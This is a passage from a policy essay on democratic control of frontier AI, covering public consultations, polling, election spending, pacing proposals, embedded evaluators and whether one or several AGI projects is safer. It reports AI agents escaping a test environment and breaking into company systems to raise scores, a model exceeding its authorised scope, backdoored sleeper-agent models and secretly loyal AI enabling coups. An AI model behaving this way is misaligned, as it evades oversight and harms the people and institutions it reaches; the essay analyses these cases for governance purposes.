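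California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose safety information. Anyone who treats Congress's inaction as public acceptance also has to treat these laws as evidence that the public did not accept the situation before they passed.

### What a consultation can authorise

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, carried out one of the best-documented public consultations by a developer. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth, Liane Lovitt and colleagues describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles, and the researchers wanted to know what the public would put in one. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Using Polis, an online platform, the participants contributed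 1,127 statements proposing principles and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals.

The software found two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers kept statements that had strong support in both, edited them into a constitution, and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in this public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's version in tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and showed less bias across nine social categories.

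The experiment was a serious attempt to learn what people want, but Anthropic was free to ignore the results. Anthropic and its partner also chose the question, the participants and the final wording. The next year, Anthropic did add one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design similar methods, but said at the outset that it didn't intend the experiments to be binding, at least for the time being.

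Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a lowest common denominator. This happened to some extent in Anthropic's experiment. Participants proposed both that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and that it should do the reverse. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so the constitution left out the question, which any government has to answer.

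A consultation can also give a mandate only on the questions it covers. Anthropic asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build more powerful models, how fast to build them, or who should control them. Ireland used a stronger process to change its constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, the 99 randomly selected members of its Citizens' Assembly recommended the change. Parliament then examined the recommendation, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The assembly's advice was influential, but the authority to change the constitution came from the voters.

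### What Americans told pollsters

If elected governments are to decide, their decisions should bear some relation to what the public wants, and most Americans say they want more caution on AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports on an Associated Press-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the survey, 64 per cent described the speed of AI development in the United States as "too fast", 27 per cent as "about right" and 8 per cent as "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said it was too fast.

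In a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, with a margin of error of 2 points (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Two-thirds thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while 22 per cent thought it was doing "about the right amount", according to The Pulse of NH's copy of the story.

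These answers don't show what people would give up for slower development. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But respondents could call both goals important without saying whether they would accept a smaller lead over China in return for more safety. The polls also give little guidance about whom people want to decide. In the AP-NORC poll 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, as did 49 per cent in the ABC poll.

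### What they voted on

The evidence is less clear on how much AI mattered in the November elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

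Both findings can be true, because an issue can influence a vote without being the main reason for it. Poll results also depend on the options offered. According to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, CNN's poll asked voters to pick the country's top issue from a list of six that did not include AI.

An August survey of 1,000 adults gives some evidence that opposition to data centres affects voting. Among people who opposed them, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that the link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey measured voting intentions, and candidates' positions may have shaped their supporters' views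 of data centres.

Voters showed their views most clearly in local ballots. According to Mills, the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review new developments.

These results shouldn't be treated as a vote on frontier AI. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. In the August survey, though, only 13 per cent of respondents mentioned broad distrust of AI or its industry when they explained their opposition in their own words, compared with 28 per cent who mentioned the environment. Residents have every right to refuse a noisy building that uses a lot of water, but Congress can't infer from their refusal how much risk of catastrophe to allow.

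### Who paid for the campaign

AI companies and investors spent heavily to influence the 2026 elections. Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which supports stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

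NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so these figures don't show that its money was more effective. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Most of the money went to primaries, in which fewer people vote.

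The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that a closely linked group put $4.8 million into Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, and she lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

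So money did not reliably buy elections or loyalty. It may do more to stop legislation, since a bill's opponents need to win in only one chamber or persuade the president to veto it. It also gives a few people far more influence than everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "egalitarian principles". The $25 million Brockman gave Leading the Future early in 2026 equals 250,000 donations of $100. It was his own money, not OpenAI's, and he dropped plans to give as much again after many OpenAI employees objected. Anthropic, as a company, gave about $40 million in support of more regulation, but that goal doesn't make its donations more democratic.

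### Overriding the states

State legislatures have acted on AI faster than Congress, and federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override them. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. By April 2026 the administration was pushing for a single federal framework, and the super PAC Leading the Future was backing candidates who opposed a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

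A single national law has a good democratic justification. A frontier model reaches every state, and voters in Texas have no say in rules made in California, but Congress represents voters in both states. This justification holds only if Congress itself decides how to regulate AI. If it cancels state laws without replacing them, those voters lose protection and developers gain the power to decide. Anthropic accepts this condition, arguing that Congress should override state law only with a federal system at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An executive order has an even weaker claim to override the states, because neither state legislators nor Congress voted for it.

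### Amodei's objection about speed

A legislature might be too slow even if nobody obstructs it. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks the first official steps are already at least a year behind the technology.

Amodei says that acting earlier, with a detailed law in 2023 or 2024, might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers, because nobody knew then what form the risks would take. Under Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules, requirements that turned out to matter very little threatened to take up most of the company's compliance effort. Such mistakes are harder to fix in law, because a legislature may not return to the subject for years, while a company can rewrite its rules in weeks.

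Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, to oversee powerful AI models, rather than leaving the decisions to companies. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw any model that failed.

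Under this kind of delegation, Congress decides what to protect people from and an agency chooses the tests. This addresses much of the problem, because an agency can revise a test without a new law. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would review these thresholds at least once a year, and developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents. A small company with a very dangerous model would escape the rules until the thresholds changed, so the agency should be able to add a developer at short notice.

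Carvão, Ancheva and Atir (2025), in *AI at the Brink*, propose another way for oversight to keep up with AI development, based partly on 49 interviews with AI industry leaders and with members of Congress and their staff. Government, industry and civil society would develop standards together, private auditors would check compliance continuously, and the law would make clear who is liable for harm. This would need no new agency. But voters can't remove members of a standards committee as they can legislators, so Congress would still have to set the level of safety the standards must achieve.

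Agencies can miss deadlines, so the effect of a deadline depends on what happens if nobody decides in time. Under an American law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, the reviewer Frances Kelsey had to keep asking for more data to prevent automatic approval. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. Under a similar default for frontier models, a slow government would delay a release instead of allowing it. Developers would then have a strong reason to want a well-staffed regulator, and legislators would have to answer for delayed cures.

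The other reply is to slow development. Amodei objects that AI moves faster than politics, but people can change either speed. Developers decide how fast to train their models, so they can't treat that speed as fixed when they explain why democracy can't keep up. Amodei seems to have accepted this by September, when he called for slower development. It would be easier for one country to slow down if China did too. But if most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and legislators need more time to decide what to do about it, the democratic case for speed is very weak.

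### Decisions by statute and the right to challenge them

A government or developer that claims democratic authority should be able to cite a statute that grants it. Congress should set the highest level of risk that developers may impose and give a named agency the power to delay or withdraw a model. The agency could change its tests and thresholds, but only Congress could raise the risk limit. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political importance, so the statute should explicitly grant the power to block a model.

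Whenever the agency approves or blocks a model, it should publish its reasons and any dissent among its experts. Developers should do the same for important decisions the law leaves to them, and announce changes to their safety principles before those changes take effect. A developer that consults the public should state beforehand which decision the result could change, and afterwards give its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Developers should disclose all their political spending, large donations by their senior executives, and any money given to groups that don't have to name their donors.

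Both developers and opponents of a release need ways to challenge these decisions. A developer should be able to appeal quickly to a court if it thinks an official has blocked its model for political reasons. Opponents have a harder task, because federal courts generally hear only people who can show a concrete injury, and few can do that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Congress could create a public advocate with access to the test results and the right to appeal approvals to an independent panel. Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action be able to use AI as capable as the government's. The advocate should have at least that much help, including secure access to the model in dispute.

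People abroad who can't vote for Congress can still have a right to be heard. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country that plans a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify the affected countries and give their public the same opportunity to comment as its own. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. A similar rule for frontier AI would give foreign safety institutes the test results before a major release and require the agency to answer their objections publicly. It shouldn't give each government a veto, since a rival could use one to obstruct American developers while its own developers continued working.

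## The claim that careful developers should stay at the front

Until legislators set limits, developers decide for themselves how fast to go. Some who consider themselves careful defend moving fast. They argue that somebody is going to build powerful AI, so it is better if cautious people are among the leaders, and that nobody can lead without moving fast.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, gives a short version of the argument. Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". If others will build powerful AI anyway, it would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave the field to developers who care less about safety. OpenAI's Charter has an older version, which says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society.

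The argument holds only if other developers would build powerful AI about as soon without this one, this developer is more careful than they are, and it will use its position for safety even when that is expensive.

How much speed the argument supports depends on what a careful developer is supposed to achieve at the front. If it has to finish first, it must go at least as fast as its fastest rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) instead wants Anthropic to change how its rivals behave, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He adds in a footnote that the approach also works, less powerfully, for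 a company that isn't in the lead.

Safety research doesn't require being in the lead either. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, but a developer a few months behind the leader can study models nearly as capable. Influence and research are therefore reasons to stay close to the front, which requires less speed than leading.

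### Would others build it as soon?

Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If one closed tomorrow, the others would probably reach the same capabilities only slightly later. This is a good answer to someone who asks why a developer doesn't quit now.

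This argument is a much weaker justification for joining the race, because the companies are so close partly from chasing one another. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", the New York Times reported. Anthropic at first tried not to add to the pressure. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. By November 2026, Amodei was writing that Anthropic had at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead, and he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

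A rough calculation shows how much a careful newcomer can speed up AI development before its entry does more harm than good. Suppose the first powerful AI would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe without the newcomer, the newcomer's AI would carry a 10 per cent risk, and the newcomer has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first. Its entry lowers the average risk to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 per cent. But the extra competition also brings powerful AI forward, leaving less time for safety work. If that work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the newcomer raises the overall risk if it brings powerful AI forward by more than about a year and a half.

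If the newcomer's example also persuades its rivals to reduce their risk from 20 to 17 per cent, the limit rises to about 2.8 years. These figures are invented, but a developer that will probably not finish first has to rely heavily on its influence over others, which can increase risk as well as reduce it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to copy the racing as well as the example.

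### More careful than whom?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei described the years since as "almost a side-by-side experiment". His evidence included Anthropic's early investment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. That investment counts in Anthropic's favour, but in a real experiment someone other than the participants would measure the results.

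The break-ins of summer 2026, which involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, offer some evidence on this claim. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and entered the systems of at least two companies to try to score higher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the incidents elsewhere, including Anthropic's, less severe, but he thinks every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's had happened to it. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, state attorney general Rob Bonta said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

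Incident counts alone can't show which developer is more careful. A company that watches its models closely will find more misbehaviour than one that hardly looks, so a long list of reported incidents may be a sign of care. For a fair comparison, the same outsiders would have to apply the same definitions at every company and adjust the counts for how much each company uses its models.

Published policies are not much easier to compare. Mowshowitz values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, partly because they contain embarrassing admissions, but he doubts that a law could specify such reports well enough to stop an unwilling developer from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its own policy.

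Even a developer that is clearly more careful than its rivals may not be careful enough, and Mowshowitz thinks none of them is. A developer's care also depends on particular people, who can leave, change their minds or answer to new shareholders. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) warn in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Anthropic's appeals to virtue and constitutionalism may obscure who holds power over its models and who is accountable for them. They are writing about Claude's character, but the warning applies at least as well to claims about the company's character.

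### When caution is expensive

Several developers can each believe they are the most careful, but they can't all be right. If each tries to stay at the front because of that belief, they race. OpenAI's promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival was a serious attempt to deal with this problem, because it gave OpenAI an alternative to racing if another developer turned out to be careful enough.

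The Charter named nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safe enough, and close enough to success, for OpenAI to stop competing with it and start helping it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI once presented this promise and its cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that gave it the right incentives. It has since removed the cap, and its April 2026 principles omit the promise, although the Charter was still on its website that June. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition.

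OpenAI has also changed its mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company eventually removed the word "safely". According to Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. These changes are weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, since engineers don't rely on the mission statement when they decide to train a model.

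A rule about when to stop is more important, and Anthropic weakened its own in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and earlier versions committed the company to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

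The careful-developer argument supports this change, because a developer that pauses alone loses ground to others who may be less careful. But a developer that reasons this way will be only as careful as its competitors allow, which is a weakness in the argument. If it will pause only when it is well ahead, and the leading companies are only months apart, it may never pause at all.

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents' break-in and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted some external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1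 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

Most of these pauses followed accidents, so they are good evidence that developers react when something goes wrong in public, but the argument depends on developers holding back beforehand. The shelved release is better evidence in OpenAI's favor, because the company presumably gave up revenue in response to its own test results. However, a company can still use a model internally after withholding it from customers.

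Anthropic provided the clearest case of restraint before an accident when it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. If Anthropic's rivals are three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

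This goes further than the revised policy requires. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The fixes are a sign of effort, but they also suggest that the company had been building frontier models with many of those problems in place.

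### Pacing as the argument's own test

A developer that hurries only because its rivals are less careful should welcome a rule that slows everyone equally, since the developer would keep its position and gain the time it says it needs. How a developer responds to proposals for such rules is therefore a good test of whether it believes its own argument.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asked only for help in developing "technical and governance tools" for pacing, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It was an easy test for OpenAI and Anthropic because they could endorse it without committing to slow development.

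In September, Amodei asked for more, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress much faster since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

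He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he thinks slowing down by a year or two would now help a great deal.

Amodei's essay proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would bring in embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside the company with the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, which dismissed the essay as fearmongering. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step.

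Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not limit developers' internal use of models to build the next ones.

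On 30 November Amodei proposed principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. As in his June proposal, the government could block dangerous models after outside tests, and this power would cover all three stages. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Regulators could also stop work on a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. The law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and developers would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

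| Measure | Who has committed to it | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators have access at Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to narrower pilots |
| A wait before a new model helps build its successor | Anthropic, as an experiment | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait |
| A delay to training | Anthropic, for one model | Anthropic has moved the start from November to January or later |
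| Shared limits on the pace of progress | No developer | Amodei has outlined a law |
| Limits agreed with China | Neither government | The two governments have agreed to hold talks and report incidents |

Anthropic has therefore done more than its rivals to act on the argument, but its waiting period is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once AI can improve itself without human help, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower end of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Either delay would be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep using older models to improve capabilities during the waits.

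Amodei can reply that a company acting alone falls further behind its competitors each day it waits, so it can't be expected to do as much as a law would require of everyone. That is fair, but it makes the law much more important than the experiment. Häggström compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks the driver should stop. Representative Greg Casar also considers slowing down inadequate, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

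Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He believes developers can build AI safely, and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or how he would discover he was wrong. Because the promise depends on the promiser's own beliefs, outsiders cannot check whether it is being kept.

### Evaluators inside the companies

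Embedded evaluators could check some of these promises. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

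OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in November. Each group gets the access its assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of the group's staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

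Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the groups OpenAI chose, but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. He notes that OpenAI tied the pilots to the voluntary White House accord it signed in September and didn't mention the promise. The pilots are also too short, because an evaluator who leaves after six weeks can't see whether the company keeps its commitments during the next training run.

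Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to what both companies promised. But both choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA, that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. But these supervisors work for public agencies with legal powers, and a bank can't replace them.

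Even those powers don't guarantee independence. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff and hope for another contract could easily become deferential too.

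A public agency should therefore license evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. The agency should rotate them among companies every couple of years, and a developer should not be able to end their access after a critical report. The law should guarantee the private staff interviews and timely publication that METR has asked for. An official who can read the full report should decide disputes over redactions. The same rules should apply to every frontier developer, because a company with a good reputation may receive less scrutiny than it needs.

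### Promises that outsiders can hold a developer to

Anthropic says it will postpone its next model beyond January if its security and alignment are not good enough by then. This promise would be far more useful if Anthropic published its definition of "good enough" before January and asked METR to report whether it had met that standard. Otherwise, Anthropic can start whenever it likes and say the condition was met.

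The 14-day wait needs similar detail. METR could inspect computer logs to see who used a new model and for what. But the wait begins only when training ends, so a developer could get much of the benefit early by using an unfinished version. The wait also covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models, and some research is hard to classify. For example, teaching a model not to cheat on its tasks makes it safer but may also make it better at them. Evaluators should also check how unfinished versions are used, and decide doubtful cases before the work begins.

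A usable stopping condition specifies an event that outsiders can observe, the work that must stop, and the evidence that would allow it to restart. For example, if a model breaks out of a test environment, the developer would have to stop using it for research on more capable models. It could resume only after evaluators had confirmed the cause and had tried and failed to make the repaired model break out again. The condition should apply whether or not the developer is ahead of its rivals, since the developer is most tempted to ignore it when the race is close.

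Developers also need a reason not to rewrite a condition when it becomes inconvenient. California's law requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can avoid the penalty by weakening a commitment instead of breaking it. The penalty is also small for companies that spend billions on computing.

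American consumer law offers a better precedent. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for applying a weaker privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. Regulators could treat models the same way. A developer that weakened its safety policy would then still have to follow the old version for any model it had already started training.

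For later models, the developer should have to give 90 days' notice and include its evaluators' assessment of how much the change would increase the risk. The regulator could reject the change or require another safeguard in its place. If a developer went ahead without approval, the regulator should be able to stop the training run and impose a fine based on the run's cost. The legal duty should cover every public safety commitment, so that a developer cannot advertise a strict policy to customers and recruits while filing a weaker one with the state.

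## One project, a few companies or many: when concentration is justified

A law that made every developer keep its promises would still leave open how many developers there should be. Some people want the United States to build AGI in a single national project. Others favor a joint project among allied governments, a few regulated private companies, or developers releasing their strongest models with open weights. These arrangements differ mainly in how many people could cause a disaster and how many could stop one. Reducing the number who could cause a disaster usually also reduces the number who could stop one.

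### What fewer developers would prevent

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares a single project with several. If there were only one, no Western rival could push it to neglect safety. But Forethought doubts that this would help much. Regulation could restrain several companies too, and competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's models and publish safety research. China might also respond by combining its own developers, which could speed up its race with the West.

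A single project would give spies fewer targets. If five companies each had a 10 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 per cent. A single project would then be safer even if its own risk were 40 per cent. Forethought thinks spies would try harder to steal from a single project, and it can't tell which effect would be larger. The government could also demand better security from each company. If each one cut its risk to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall below 10 per cent.

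Limiting access matters most for weapons that one person could use alone. Suppose that one person in ten million would try to make a deadly pathogen, and that an AI model would give each attempt a 1 per cent chance of success. If 100 million people have the model, about ten will try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If a billion people have it, the chance is 63 per cent, and if only 1,000 do, it is about one in a million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why someone might reasonably want to keep such a model from the public. Several companies could each restrict the same dangerous capability, so this argument doesn't show that there should be only one developer.

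### How a small group could seize power

People who try to seize power usually need many others to help them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow. Some crews changed sides, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties and supply them to the army. A few insiders could also keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves and use them to gain influence until they were ready to take over.

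Nobody has attempted such a coup, but researchers have tested whether a developer could hide a model's real behaviour, which is one part of the argument. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

Outsiders may still detect a hidden aim if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

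A single project would have no competitor with both the skill to discover a secret loyalty in its AI and a reason to expose it. It also wouldn't need to sell its best systems to stay ahead, so everyone else might have much weaker AI. With several projects, more leaders could attempt a coup, but each would face rivals with comparable AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army bought its robots from three developers, a secret loyalty in one developer's robots would not give that developer control of the whole army.

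Depending on one supplier is dangerous even if nobody is trying to gain power. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Organisations that used other security software kept working. If every hospital and bank relied on the same AI model, one flaw could affect them all.

Forethought's best guess is that combining the Western projects into one would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain about this, but more sure that nobody should be confident a single project would be good.

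### A national project

The best argument for a national project is that an elected government could control it directly. The president could order a pause without worrying that another American developer would overtake the project, and Congress could cut off its money. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a poor example of democratic control, though supporters often cite it.

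At first, the War Department hid the Manhattan Project's costs elsewhere in the military budget. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders about the bomb, and in June he told four senators. By then he had briefed seven of the 531 members of Congress on a project that employed about 125,000 people and cost about $2 billion. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in 1945. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wartime spending, had asked about the project in 1943 but dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

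People inside the project had trouble objecting too. In July 1945, seventy scientists in Chicago signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard. It asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Officials kept the petition within the War Department, and Truman never saw it.

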